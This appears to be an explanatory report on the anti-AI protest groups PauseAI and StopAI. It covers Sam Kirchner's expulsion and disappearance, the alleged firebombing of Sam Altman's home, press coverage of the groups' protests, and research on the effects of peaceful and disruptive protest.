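StopAI suffered more than PauseAI. In November 2025 it expelled its co-founder Sam Kirchner, saying he had assaulted another member. A few days later he disappeared, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. PauseAI came under suspicion in April 2026, when a young man who had posted on its Discord server allegedly threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home. Both groups condemned the violence, and there is no evidence that either planned or encouraged it.

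### Kirchner's expulsion

Most of what the public knows about the expulsion comes from StopAI's statement, which said that Kirchner had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's funds. Fortune later named the member as Matthew Hall, a StopAI leader. According to StopAI, Kirchner had also renounced nonviolence, and his erratic behaviour made Hall fear that he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. The group kept Kirchner away from the money, told the police about its concerns and expelled him.

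Members met Kirchner later on the day of the assault. They said he accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done, and they did not think he was an immediate threat or could get a weapon. They were still in contact with him on the evening of Thursday 20 November. The next morning they found his West Oakland home unlocked and no sign of him. According to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, Remmelt Ellen wrote that he had left his phone and laptop behind.

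Hours before the lockdown, Kirchner posted on social media that he was no longer part of StopAI, but he doesn't seem to have given his own account of the assault.

### The lockdown of 21 November

Just before 11 am that Friday, someone called 911 about a man allegedly making threats near OpenAI's offices in Mission Bay, WIRED reported. OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside and sent them three pictures of the suspect. It also told them to take off their badges when they left the building and to avoid wearing clothes with the company's logo. Later, a senior member of its security team wrote that there was no sign of an active threat.

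Several alarming claims about Kirchner date from that day, and nobody seems to have confirmed them.

| Claim | Source of the claim | Reasons for caution |
|---|---|---|
| He threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people" | Callers to the police, in Fortune | StopAI said it knew of no specific threat |
| He might have bought weapons | A police radio recording, in WIRED | StopAI had believed he had no weapon |
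| He had "expressed interest" in physically harming OpenAI's employees | OpenAI's message to staff, in WIRED | The company did not say how it knew |

The claims may all come from the same few people, though they seem to support one another. StopAI had shared its fears with the police and the companies' security teams. Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of a Wall Street Journal report, also says that Kirchner's friends warned the police. OpenAI may have been passing on what those friends feared. Locking the doors was still sensible, since the friends knew him well and a few hours indoors was a small inconvenience for the staff.

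According to Omni, Kirchner told a friend at their last meeting that he was done and that it was too late for nonviolence. This fits StopAI's account, but it does not show that he planned to murder people at particular offices.

His disappearance doesn't settle the matter either. Kirchner was due in court that day over the blockades, so he may have been running from a trial. StopAI also worried that he might be a danger to himself. Techdirt reported that in early December the police were still looking for him and warned that he could be armed and dangerous. Nobody knew where he was when the Journal's report came out in July 2026, and there doesn't seem to be any later news. No one has reported an attack by him.

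### The attack on Altman's home

Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, of travelling to San Francisco to kill Altman. They allege that at about 4 am on 10 April 2026 he threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, setting fire to an outside gate. They allege that less than an hour later he went to OpenAI's headquarters, three miles away, and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was injured at either place, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

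According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), Moreno-Gama hit the headquarters' glass doors with a chair and said he had come to kill anyone inside. Police found him with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document whose first part was titled "Your Last Warning". In it he allegedly admitted trying to kill Altman, called for the killing of other AI executives and investors, and listed names and addresses. He also wrote about "our impending extinction", OPB reported.

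FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* reported that the authorities had labelled the attack domestic terrorism. The U.S. Attorney said, more cautiously, that his office would treat it as terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had wanted to change public policy or coerce officials.

Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. The second charge may not refer to a gun, because federal law also counts a firebomb as a firearm. But two days after the attack, a hotel housekeeper found a gun in a room registered to him, according to Maxwell (2026), *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*.

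San Francisco's District Attorney separately charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty in May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, had called the case "a property crime at best," according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). The Associated Press (2026) reported that she also told reporters he had been publicly advocating "peaceful measures" against the danger of AI.

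By July, Ward was saying that her client had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. His diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, in which a court suspends a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment, but the defence was not pursuing this for the time being. The latest report on the case seems to be ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), which gave 19 August as the date of the preliminary hearing, where a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial. No court seems to have decided yet whether he is guilty.

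Police have also looked for a possible accomplice, a young woman who called his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, because a friend or relative could have made it without knowing what he was planning.

Two days after the firebombing, someone in a passing car fired a shot at Altman's home. Police arrested two people, but IBTimes UK's *Suspect Who Threw Molotov at Sam Altman's Mansion Motivated By Anti-AI Stance* (2026) found no confirmed connection to Moreno-Gama.

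### The suspect's contact with both groups

PauseAI and StopAI both say that Moreno-Gama was never a member, but he had been in contact with both. PauseAI told Fortune that he joined its public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages, none with an explicit call to violence. In December 2025 he wrote there, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Many peaceful campaigners could have written that message, although it looks ominous now. Elmore said Moreno-Gama had no official role and had gone no further toward joining the group.

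According to StopAI, Moreno-Gama introduced himself on its public forum several months before the attack and then asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone gave him a firm yes, and he stopped posting.

StopAI had a clear rule and applied it, which probably kept violent talk off the forum. But once the user who had asked about the rules stopped posting, nobody there was likely to notice if his ideas became more dangerous. If someone had warned the police, they would have had little to investigate, because he had not threatened anyone.

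### How the groups responded

In November StopAI faced a danger from one of its own founders. It disavowed him "in the strongest possible terms" and warned the companies it wanted to shut down. It seems to have put their employees' safety ahead of its own reputation, because the warning was bound to make the dispute public.

PauseAI US distanced itself from StopAI, listed its protest rules, and condemned violence "categorically". It said its mission was to deliver "a moral message, never a threat".

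At the end of its statement, StopAI told Kirchner directly that its members cared about him and that, as far as they knew, he had not "yet crossed a line you can't come back from". The statement's last words were "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win."

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum found this ending "really inappropriate", because hundreds of people had spent that day afraid that Kirchner, StopAI's co-founder, might hurt them. The commenter also thought that he should never work on AI issues again, and that StopAI did not seem to agree. Someone replied that StopAI presumably meant only that he had not actually harmed anyone yet. This is a charitable reading, since StopAI accused him of assaulting a member in the same statement.

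The appeal to Kirchner was reasonable, because a man who believes he has already ruined his life may be more dangerous than one who thinks he can still come home. The slogan is harder to defend. StopAI may have meant it as a promise to keep campaigning, or as a jab at PauseAI's name, but an OpenAI employee who had just been hiding a badge could easily have taken it as a threat. PauseAI US rejects protest signs for much smaller ambiguities. The slogan could also have encouraged Kirchner, who was missing and had reportedly given up on nonviolence.

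After the attack in April, StopAI said on X that it had removed both Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025 and that it had always been nonviolent. Mentioning the two founders together was unfair to Reichstadter, whom nobody seems to have accused of violence.

Altman wrote that fear of AI was justified but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute condemned the violence.

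Fortune concluded that StopAI's momentum "unraveled" after Kirchner disappeared, but the group kept protesting under new leaders. One of them, Valerie Sizemore, said after the April attack that some members were anxious about being associated with it. Elmore said she was being "really smeared with a connection" to the attack.

### Is a group that breaks the law harder to keep nonviolent?

The argument that civil disobedience can lead to violence rests mostly on Kirchner. StopAI had told its supporters that a few people could stop AGI by blocking doors, and by November 2025 the blockades had visibly failed. Someone who believed that extinction was close and had already gone further than PauseAI allowed might conclude that he had to go further still. Kirchner's reported remark that it was too late for nonviolence is consistent with this.

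A rough calculation also counts against StopAI. Suppose PauseAI had ten times as many active members as StopAI, and breaking the law did not affect how likely each member was to become violent. The chance that the one known assault would happen inside StopAI would then be one in eleven. But one case is very little evidence, and people became interested in the comparison only after the assault. Fights over money also happen in organisations that never break the law.

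PauseAI had expelled both of StopAI's founders, so StopAI might have had a more volatile founder even if the sit-ins changed nobody. If so, PauseAI's strictness protected PauseAI without making Kirchner any less dangerous.

Other members of StopAI are evidence against the theory that civil disobedience leads to violence. Reichstadter and Kaufmyn have broken the law for years in several campaigns without any report of violence. Moreno-Gama doesn't fit the theory either, because he had spent far longer on the server of PauseAI, which obeys the law, and left StopAI's forum as soon as he learned its rule about violence. The evidence slightly favours the view that StopAI attracted more risk, but it doesn't show that civil disobedience caused that risk.

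### Is fear of extinction the common factor?

The alternative view is that the violence came from individuals whom both groups rejected but who shared the groups' fear of extinction. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher and long-standing critic of these groups, told Fortune that "apocalyptic AI rhetoric" can radicalise young, anxious people even if nobody calls for violence. She pointed to the 2025 lockdown as an earlier warning sign.

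Moreno-Gama's alleged writings support her. Kirchner is a less clear example. He co-founded a group that warned of extinction, but he also said in a StopAI press release that he would find life "not worth living" if AI took over scientific discovery and people's jobs. It is also only partly true that the groups rejected him, because he led StopAI for more than a year before it expelled him.

People have also committed violence over AI for other reasons. In April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note reading "no data centers", according to Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026). Nothing in that report suggests that the attacker was thinking about superintelligence.

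Very few people who fear extinction become violent. The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence had 134,015 signatures. Even if Kirchner and Moreno-Gama had both signed it, and both were guilty of everything alleged, that would be one signatory in about 67,000. Weiss-Blatt could still be right, since the rhetoric could make violence several times more likely while leaving it rare. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar people who had and hadn't heard these warnings.

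If Moreno-Gama was psychotic, as his lawyer says, the warnings about AI may have become the focus of his illness without causing it, though they could still have influenced whom he attacked.

Warning of extinction also doesn't commit anyone to violence. Altman's death would not have stopped OpenAI, let alone its competitors, and it would probably have made governments less willing to listen to anyone asking for a pause. Even someone terrified of AI therefore has good reason to reject such an attack. But frightened people do not always reason this way, so campaigners who call the danger imminent should explain at the same time why violence would make it worse.

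Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Fortune that it would be wrong to blame such attacks on the mere existence of protest groups, and that ignoring people's concerns can push some of them towards extremism. Sizemore likewise thought that nonviolent organising had become more important because it gives people "something other than violence to do". Moreno-Gama found both groups and allegedly attacked Altman anyway. Nonviolent organising may have deterred others, but there is no way to know how many attacks it prevented.

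## How did the press cover the protests?

The threats against OpenAI's staff and the attack on Altman's home got much more press than any protest by PauseAI or StopAI. PauseAI's demonstrations in February and May 2024 each received at least four articles, while StopAI's three blockades that autumn seem to have received none. StopAI became national news in November 2025, when an investigator from the public defender's office surprised Altman on stage and one of the group's founders disappeared. Most of those stories included little about why the group wanted to stop AI.

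### February 2024: the Pentagon in the headlines

The organisers of the February protest had two messages, that OpenAI should not work for the Pentagon and that companies should stop building AGI. The Pentagon message got into more headlines. A copy of PauseAI's announcement on Longterm Wiki lists articles by Bloomberg, ReadWrite and VentureBeat, all with the military or the Pentagon in the headline or web address. A fourth article, The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office*, had only AGI in its headline.

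VentureBeat's article discussed AGI more than its headline suggests, but left out PauseAI's main fear. PauseAI's announcement had warned that AI might destroy humanity. The article reported that PauseAI wanted AGI to be safe, but never mentioned extinction or explained how people could lose control of a very capable system. Its reporter wrote of a change in "power dynamics and decision-making in society", and the only danger anyone described in detail was Kirchner's, that people would lose the meaning they get from work.

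VentureBeat quoted only the two organisers and did not say what OpenAI was doing for the Pentagon. The Decoder reported that the work concerned cybersecurity, which is probably not what most people imagine when they hear that a company works for the military.

The Decoder may not have had a reporter there. Its editors noted in a German caption that their picture showed a different scene, and its estimate of "dozens" matches VentureBeat's, so four articles do not necessarily mean that four reporters attended.

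### May 2024: a summit and a product launch

A *news peg* is a current event that gives journalists a reason to run a story now. The AI summit in Seoul was the news peg for the May protest. Gordon opened her TIME article with the summit, and KQED mentioned it in its first sentence. KQED also used the summit to show that PauseAI, whose protest outside an office drew about a dozen people, was "not alone in its concerns", quoting the warning about the risk of catastrophic harm in the declaration that 28 governments had signed at Bletchley Park.

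Timing a protest to a summit did not always attract much press coverage, as Elmore had found with her park protest before the Bletchley summit. PauseAI timed its November 2024 protests to the meeting of AI safety institutes in San Francisco, but no reporter seems to have published even a headcount.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on the day of the May protest, and the launch competed with the protest for attention mainly in KQED's headline, which mentioned the company's "big update" before the protesters. The article gave the launch only one paragraph. KQED illustrated the story with an old photograph of the OpenAI logo on a phone instead of a picture of the protesters. Gordon, writing from London, did not mention the launch. Other San Francisco reporters may have skipped the protest to write about GPT-4o, but a politics reporter wrote KQED's article and probably had less reason to do so.

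The launch could have helped PauseAI explain its demand. The group wanted nobody to train models more powerful than GPT-4, and OpenAI was presenting what KQED called a more advanced version of its model. KQED reported the demand and the launch without connecting them. It also gave PauseAI's limit as "more powerful than ChatGPT". ChatGPT is a product whose underlying model changes over time, so readers could not easily have made the connection.

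Gordon explained the risk most fully. She wrote that because experts do not understand the inner workings of systems like ChatGPT, they could badly misjudge how more powerful systems would behave, and that those more powerful systems might gain control of weapons. She also cited a report commissioned by the US government that compared the arrival of AGI to that of nuclear weapons.

But she understated PauseAI's demand. She wrote that companies could continue if they agreed to thorough safety evaluations. A company could agree to that the next day, but Elmore had asked in February for an indefinite pause until AGI was safe.

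For the opposing view, Gordon quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who thought people were exploiting fear of AI and might scare the public away from a beneficial technology. LeCun had told WIRED this five months earlier, so he was not replying to the protesters. His remark also does not address their argument, because a technology can be very beneficial and still be hard to control.

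Neither reporter made much of the small crowds. KQED gave its count in the first sentence and moved on. Gordon called PauseAI "small but growing" and quoted two chants without mocking them. Neither they nor VentureBeat called the protesters "doomers", a common put-down for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. WIRED gave more attention to disagreements inside the movement, reporting that some members were discussing sit-ins.

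### Five people outside a house

In July 2024, five labour activists who belonged to neither PauseAI nor StopAI protested outside a San Francisco house linked to Altman. They talked mostly about jobs, driverless cars and companies that use artists' work without permission. Local News Matters published a full article about them by an intern, *Outside purported home of OpenAI's CEO, protesters decry AI risks, urge regulations* (2024).

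OpenAI did not respond to the intern's request for comment. It had not responded to KQED in May either, and it did not respond when KQED wrote about StopAI in December 2025. Its silence helped the protesters by leaving their claims unanswered in print, but it also left reporters without the dispute that often makes a protest a bigger story.

### Did the blockades get "attention around the world"?

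There does not seem to be any news report from the time about StopAI's blockades of OpenAI's entrances in September and October 2024. StopAI could reasonably have expected several, since five people had got an article in July and it had announced the October blockade in a press release with a time, a place and a promise of arrests. The surviving accounts come from StopAI itself, such as Ellen's forum post and the invitation to the trial planned for January 2025. StopAI's event page records five attendees for the trial.

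A local broadcaster could have mentioned the blockades without leaving anything online, and reporters were busy in October because the blockade took place two weeks before a presidential election. Even allowing for both, press coverage appears to have been small.

Reichstadter later said in KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* that StopAI's blockades from October to February "have gotten attention around the world". There is no sign of this for October 2024. The chaining of OpenAI's doors in February 2025 attracted reporters, but the only outlets known to have covered it at the time were local: the television station KTVU, the San Francisco Chronicle, KQED and the student newspaper Golden Gate Xpress. Futurism later called the protest "widely covered", which seems true only of the Bay Area.

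Even in February, the press covered more than the blockade. StopAI had advertised the protest as a demand for justice for the OpenAI whistleblower Suchir Balaji, and Golden Gate Xpress mentioned him in its headline. KTVU led with StopAI's fear of extinction and quoted a protester who said OpenAI had no proof that a smarter-than-human system would "stay safe forever". The quote brought the core of StopAI's argument to a general audience.

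Reichstadter also said, correctly, that the blockades were the reason Altman received a subpoena, since there would have been no trial without the arrests. The subpoena brought the blockades national attention more than eight months after the last one.

### The hunger strike, September 2025

Reichstadter's next protest, a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, did not obstruct anyone. He demanded that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, meet him, acknowledge that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and call for an end to its development. Amodei did not respond. Reichstadter ended the strike after 30 days because, he told Gazetteer SF, his "body was beginning to shut down". Transformer counted three people on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices that month.

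Levy, reporting for the public radio station KALW, listed the strike among StopAI's actions. But UnHerd says Reichstadter had left the group in August amid internal disputes, so StopAI got some of the credit for a former member's protest. Gazetteer SF still described him as affiliated with StopAI in June 2026, which suggests the break was not very clear to outsiders.

According to Gazetteer SF, the strike made headlines, though it is hard to say how many. Reporters had a month to visit, which was an advantage over a blockade. In the *Day 16* interview, Reichstadter explained at length why he wanted a permanent ban and how he thought protest had changed the country before. Stories about his blockades usually covered the police as well.

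### The subpoena and the missing founder

On 3 November 2025, an investigator from the public defender's office walked on stage and served Altman with a subpoena. Briefly's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search* quotes the San Francisco news site SFGATE, which wrote that the confrontation "quickly went viral" and brought the activists more visibility.

StopAI claimed responsibility on social media, but according to the public defender's office, the group had not planned the scene as a publicity stunt. A spokesperson for the office said in a statement quoted by Futurism that investigators had already tried several times to serve Altman at OpenAI's headquarters and through its online portal. The scene, which did more than any other to make StopAI known, therefore happened partly because the ordinary methods had failed.

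The coverage did less to explain StopAI's argument. Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event* introduces StopAI as a group that had protested at OpenAI and allegedly blocked its entrances. Futurism said the group claimed that the blockades were nonviolent protest "protected by law". This differs from the necessity defence, and someone who read only Futurism's summary would not know that the case was about human extinction.

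Eighteen days later OpenAI locked down its offices, and press coverage shifted to Kirchner, whose disappearance became national news. SFGATE wrote that StopAI's campaign had been "picking up some steam" before he disappeared.

Transformer published two articles the following week. One, *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, discusses the pitfalls of activism in light of the lockdown. The other, a guide to the protest groups, covers StopAI's blockades, its subpoena and the insults its members had shouted at conferences, but doesn't explain why the group thinks AGI can't be made safe. The guide also mentions PauseAI's 2024 protest at OpenAI, because PauseAI had organised it with the man now suspected of making threats. After PauseAI supporters objected to the label "anti-AI", Transformer added a note that not all the groups oppose every form of AI.

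The lockdown continued to shape the coverage. Fortune returned to it in April 2026, when it profiled both groups after the attack on Altman's home. In July, the Wall Street Journal introduced the wider backlash against AI by describing "an intense 27-year-old activist" who had led sit-ins at OpenAI. The passage, which Slashdot quoted, evidently refers to Kirchner.

### One reporter at the trial

StopAI had hoped that its trial would draw public attention to the danger of extinction. When Kaufmyn's trial opened in June 2026, about 20 members held a press conference on the steps of City Hall, but Gazetteer SF was the only outlet that came.

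Kaufmyn said the court had told her only the previous Thursday to appear, which left little time to invite people, and that many were probably watching the livestream. Gazetteer SF added that StopAI had a meager online presence and that its organisers could be hard to reach. The short notice probably mattered, but so did the time that had passed since the subpoena. Levy had seen reporters on the courthouse steps in November, when the subpoena was less than three weeks old.

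The verdict and the jail sentence got far more coverage, including from CBS News and from outlets in Britain, India and Israel. The San Francisco District Attorney's press release described the chain, the charges and the refusal to move, but didn't mention why the protesters were there. In August, The Note's *The first anti-AI protester to be jailed has a message for OpenAI* led with the claim that Kaufmyn was the first person jailed for protesting against AI. The message mentioned in the headline was "Regain your humanity", which appeals to the companies' conscience but doesn't explain what she feared.

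### What drew reporters?

| Event | People taking part | Arrests | Kinds of outlet | Was the fear of extinction in the coverage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024: PauseAI and No AGI at OpenAI | Dozens | None reported | Technology and business press | Not in VentureBeat |
| May 2024: PauseAI's international protest | About 20 in London, about 12 in San Francisco | None reported | News magazine, public broadcaster, technology press | Yes |
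| July 2024: labour activists at Altman's reported home | 5 | None reported | Local news site | No, they had other concerns |
| September and October 2024: StopAI's blockades | Unknown | At least two people charged | None found | |
| February 2025: StopAI's chained doors | About 35 | 3 | Local television, newspaper and public broadcaster, student newspaper | Yes |
| September 2025: hunger strike at Anthropic | 1 | None reported | Local and specialist press, interviews | Yes, in interviews |
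| November 2025: Altman's subpoena | 1 investigator | None | National and online press | Little |
| November 2025: Kirchner's disappearance | 1 | None, but a warrant | National and foreign press | Little |
| June 2026: press conference before the trial | About 20 | None | One local outlet | Yes |
| June to August 2026: Kaufmyn's verdict and jailing | 1 defendant | 14-day sentence | National and foreign press | In some reports |

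Crowd size explains very little of the coverage. A protest of five people got an article in July 2024, while one of 20 drew a single reporter in June 2026, and the subpoena made national news without any protesters in the room. Arrests don't explain much either. StopAI's first blockades led to criminal charges but no known coverage, and the three arrests of February 2025 led mostly to local stories.

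The events that drew national coverage each involved one person in a dramatic situation: Sam Altman receiving court papers in front of an audience, a founder who had vanished after alleged threats, and a retired teacher going to jail. A reporter could explain any of these in a headline to someone who had never heard of StopAI. Altman's fame probably helped, and may also be why a five-person protest at his reported home got a full article.

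However, these are only ten events, and each combined several features. The subpoena involved Altman, a celebrated basketball coach, a live audience and a trial, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the coverage. Unlike chaining a door, it would also have been hard for the group to repeat, because the group could not arrange for Altman to be on stage with a subpoena outstanding.

Reporters mostly covered the protesters' argument in the least detail when events were most dramatic. One reason is that a threat or a confrontation can fill an article by itself, while a reporter at a quiet protest has little to write about except what the protesters think. A bigger crowd doesn't necessarily lead to fuller coverage of the argument. Transformer reported that PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction at the 2026 London march, but that the other speakers included a lecturer who had won a class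 action against Apple over its App Store prices.

KQED's December 2025 article is an exception. It covered an arrest and a missing defendant, but it also included Hinton's 20% estimate, Kaufmyn's fear of extinction within one to three years, and Kirchner's argument that nobody can prove a smarter system will stay safe. Its reporter, Brian Krans, already knew what the group believed, since he had photographed the chained doors in February and had an interview with Kirchner from that day.

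## What does research say about peaceful and disruptive protest?

Large, peaceful protests probably help their causes, at least in the United States, where the best studies find that they win votes. The evidence on disruptive protest is mixed. Blockades usually make people like the group responsible less, and researchers disagree about whether they help the movement's more moderate groups or its policy goals. Nearly all of this research is about movements much larger than PauseAI or StopAI, and nobody seems to have run an experiment on AI protests.

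### Which effects need a crowd?

A protest can change people's opinions or make an issue matter more to those who already agree. It can show politicians how many voters care. It can also recruit supporters, because people who meet at a rally may give money or come to the next one.

A protest meant to show wide public support needs a large crowd. Wouters and Walgrave (2017) studied 65% of Belgium's elected politicians and found that protests influenced how important the politicians thought an issue was, what position they took and what they intended to do. According to Faunalytics' *Effective Advocacy For Animals Through Protest*, the size of the protest and the unity of its message mattered most. Twenty people outside a ministry would therefore do little to impress politicians, and might even suggest that few voters care.

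Protesters need an audience to change opinions or raise an issue's salience, and the news can provide one. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) argues that groups with little power use methods such as disruption to capture the media's attention. In November 2022, for example, the British climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blockading the M25, the motorway around London, often with only one or two people on each gantry above the road. Afterwards, 92% of people surveyed by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest, said they had heard of the group, though 87% had already said so before the blockade.

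A movement can start recruiting with a handful of people, though a bigger rally helps it more. An early version of a study by Madestam and colleagues (2011) found that the weather on the day of the conservative Tea Party movement's first rallies predicted its later donations, media coverage and social networking activity.

### Rain and the Tea Party

It is hard to tell whether protests cause political change. If a party does well in places where its supporters rallied, the rallies may have won votes, or people there may have favoured the party already. In *Do Political Protests Matter* (2013), Madestam, Shoag and colleagues used the weather to separate these explanations.

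The Tea Party held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. Rain kept some people at home, and whether it rained in a county that day was unrelated to the county's politics. Researchers therefore used the counties with unexpected rain as a control group for those that stayed dry.

Rain on the day of a county's rally reduced the Republican vote in the 2010 midterm elections by the equivalent of 1.04% of the county's population, and the party's vote share by 1.55 percentage points. Each additional protester added an estimated 12.59 Republican votes. These figures imply that in a county of 100,000 people, dry weather brought about 83 more people to the rally and gave the Republicans 1,040 more votes a year and a half later. Madestam and colleagues also found that members of Congress voted more conservatively after large protests in their districts.

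"Do Political Protests Matter? Evidence from the Tea Party Movement" concludes that the rallies changed political views and didn't only reveal them. Its survey results support this, since strong support for the Tea Party was 5.7 points higher where it stayed dry. But Democrats did not get more votes where it rained, so the rallies seem to have worked mainly by getting sympathetic people to vote.

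The researchers checked that rain on the day of the rallies did not predict the results of the 2008 election, which had already happened. They also tested rain on 627 other dates, and on almost none of them did it predict the later election results as well as rain on the day of the rallies. The comparison with other dates matters because neighbouring counties usually get the same weather, so 2,758 counties provide much less evidence than 2,758 independent experiments would.

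The estimate per protester is less certain than the effect of the rain because the researchers had to assume that rain mattered only by reducing attendance. A sunny rally may also be livelier and look better on television, and if those qualities won votes, the estimate per protester is too high.

### How far does this evidence extend?

Michael Dickens, who had donated to PauseAI US and other AI safety groups, reviewed the strongest research on protest in *Do protests work* (2025). He said he would prefer to find that protests work. He excluded laboratory experiments and ordinary correlational studies, which left five studies that used weather or similar chance variation to isolate the effects of protests. He estimated a 90% chance that protests work in certain contexts.

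The five studies vary in quality. One found that rain on the first Earth Day, in April 1970, predicted weaker support for environmental spending and more birth defects years later, while rain on other days did not. The supposed explanation is that Earth Day reduced pollution, but only one of five pollutants changed clearly, and two moved slightly in the wrong direction. In a study of the 2017 Women's March, rain did not predict attendance, so the researchers used a combination of weather measures that an algorithm selected.

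Dickens rejected a study that used weather to estimate how the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests affected the vote, because it failed its own test. The weather in six of nine periods without the protests also appeared to affect the vote. Weather in April could not have kept people away from protests in June, so something else was probably producing the result.

For his main estimate, Dickens combined the Tea Party and Women's March studies. He estimated that when an extra 1% of the population protested, the vote share of the candidates they favoured rose by about 12 percentage points. To allow for the possibility that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished, he then added one hypothetical study with no effect for each real one. The estimate fell to 6.4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

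Dickens also reports a meta-analysis of laboratory experiments in which people supported a cause more after reading about nonviolent protest for it. The average effect was 0.39 standard deviations in published studies but only 0.22 in unpublished ones, which suggests that the published research may exaggerate the effect. However, the difference disappeared after adjustment for the kinds of protest.

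Dickens's review is careful, although he misdates the Tea Party votes to 2012. It is hard to apply to PauseAI mainly because the weather studies all concern large, nationwide American protests. Dickens points out that movements this popular could not have been asking for anything far outside respectable opinion. The Tea Party's supporters could also vote for an existing party that shared many of their views, while PauseAI's supporters in 2024 had no major party that wanted a pause.

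The study would be hard to repeat with small protests. If the Tea Party estimate applied to the 20 people who came to the ministry in London, they would have won about 250 votes in a city of roughly nine million, too few to detect. The lack of evidence about small protests therefore doesn't show that they fail.

### Peaceful and violent protest in the 1960s

Wasow's study of Black protest in the United States is the best-known comparison of peaceful and violent methods. He found that the Democrats' share of the presidential vote was 1.6–2.5% higher in counties near nonviolent protests than in similar counties elsewhere, according to PoliSciData. Violence by protesters in 1968 probably moved 1.5–7.9% of white voters to the Republicans and may have decided that year's election.

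Wasow's evidence is more convincing for the effect of violence than for the effect of peaceful protest. He used rainfall to study the violence, as Madestam and colleagues did for the Tea Party, and Dickens reports the resulting estimate as a loss of 5.56 points among white voters (standard error 2.48). For peaceful protest, Wasow matched similar counties, and Dickens objects that protesters may have been more active in places already moving towards the Democrats.

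The violence studied was mostly rioting, so the findings are weak evidence about protesters who block a door by sitting in front of it. Ryan Enos, a political scientist, also warned in Stanford Social Innovation Review that the 1960s riots caused far more destruction than recent ones and happened when racial tension was close to its peak.

StopAI and PauseAI could both cite Wasow's findings on nonviolence, because many civil rights protesters broke the law without being violent. But the civil rights protests gained the most favourable coverage when the authorities or vigilantes attacked the protesters. Without such attacks, a sit-in lacks much of what made those protests powerful, and in San Francisco the police offered StopAI's protesters a place on the pavement a few feet away.

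### What happens when protesters become disruptive?

In 2020, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff studied what they called the activist's dilemma, in which extreme protest tactics attract attention but can reduce support for the group that uses them. In a series of experiments, they described protests to Americans and varied how extreme the tactics were. They counted a tactic as extreme if people saw it as highly disruptive, harmful to others or both. Extreme tactics typically reduced support for the group.

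Experiments that randomly assign participants to read descriptions of different protests can show whether the tactic caused a difference in attitudes. But every participant has to read about a protest, whereas in real life they might never hear of it. The experiments therefore leave out publicity, the main advantage that disruptive protesters claim, and they measure attitudes minutes later instead of months later.

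*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, reports similar results from a much larger French experiment, with 8,001 people representative of the population. Some read about a peaceful march, an occupied office building, blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure, and a control group did not. The extreme actions reduced support for the protesting group, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and the reductions were larger for more extreme actions. Occupying an office is the closest of the four to what StopAI did, and it probably did not reduce support the most.

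Nylund and colleagues found a narrower effect when they asked 178 Australian psychology students and 511 British people about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded and spray-painted property. The blockade turned people against the activists, but Nylund told Anthropocene Magazine (*The backlash paradox of radical climate protests*, 2025) that there was no evidence that the wider movement or climate action lost support.

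The two results may be consistent, since disruption may reduce support for the cause by an amount that only the larger French study could detect. If half of Nylund's British participants read about each kind of protest, that study could reliably detect only differences of about a quarter of a standard deviation or more. If the French study's groups were equal, each had about 1,600 people, and the study could detect a difference less than half that size.

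#### An experiment with real news articles

To test the effect of news coverage, Clara Vandeweerdt's British team collected every mainstream news article about disruptive environmental protests published in the two years to October 2025. They chose 100 at random, giving widely read articles a better chance of selection, then showed one article each to 2,573 people and none to another 649.

The preliminary results, described by Vandeweerdt, in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, point in different directions:

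- The share who named the environment as a top national problem rose by 13%, from a baseline of 13%.
- The share who supported three environmental policies rose by 3%, from a baseline of 47%.
- The share who saw themselves as environmentalists fell by 5%, from a baseline of 54%.

These are probably percentage points, because with only 649 people in the control group, a smaller change would be hard to distinguish from chance. Whether people name the environment as a problem right after reading about it is a poor measure of whether it stays on their minds. The paper compares each article's effect to a raindrop that might join a river or dry up.

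The study's control group read nothing, so it can't show that a blockade works better than a march, only that news about a blockade may do more good than no news. This comparison is still useful for a small group, because reporters often ignore its marches. But the comparison applies only if reporters cover the blockade, and they seem to have ignored StopAI's first three.

### Do radicals help moderates?

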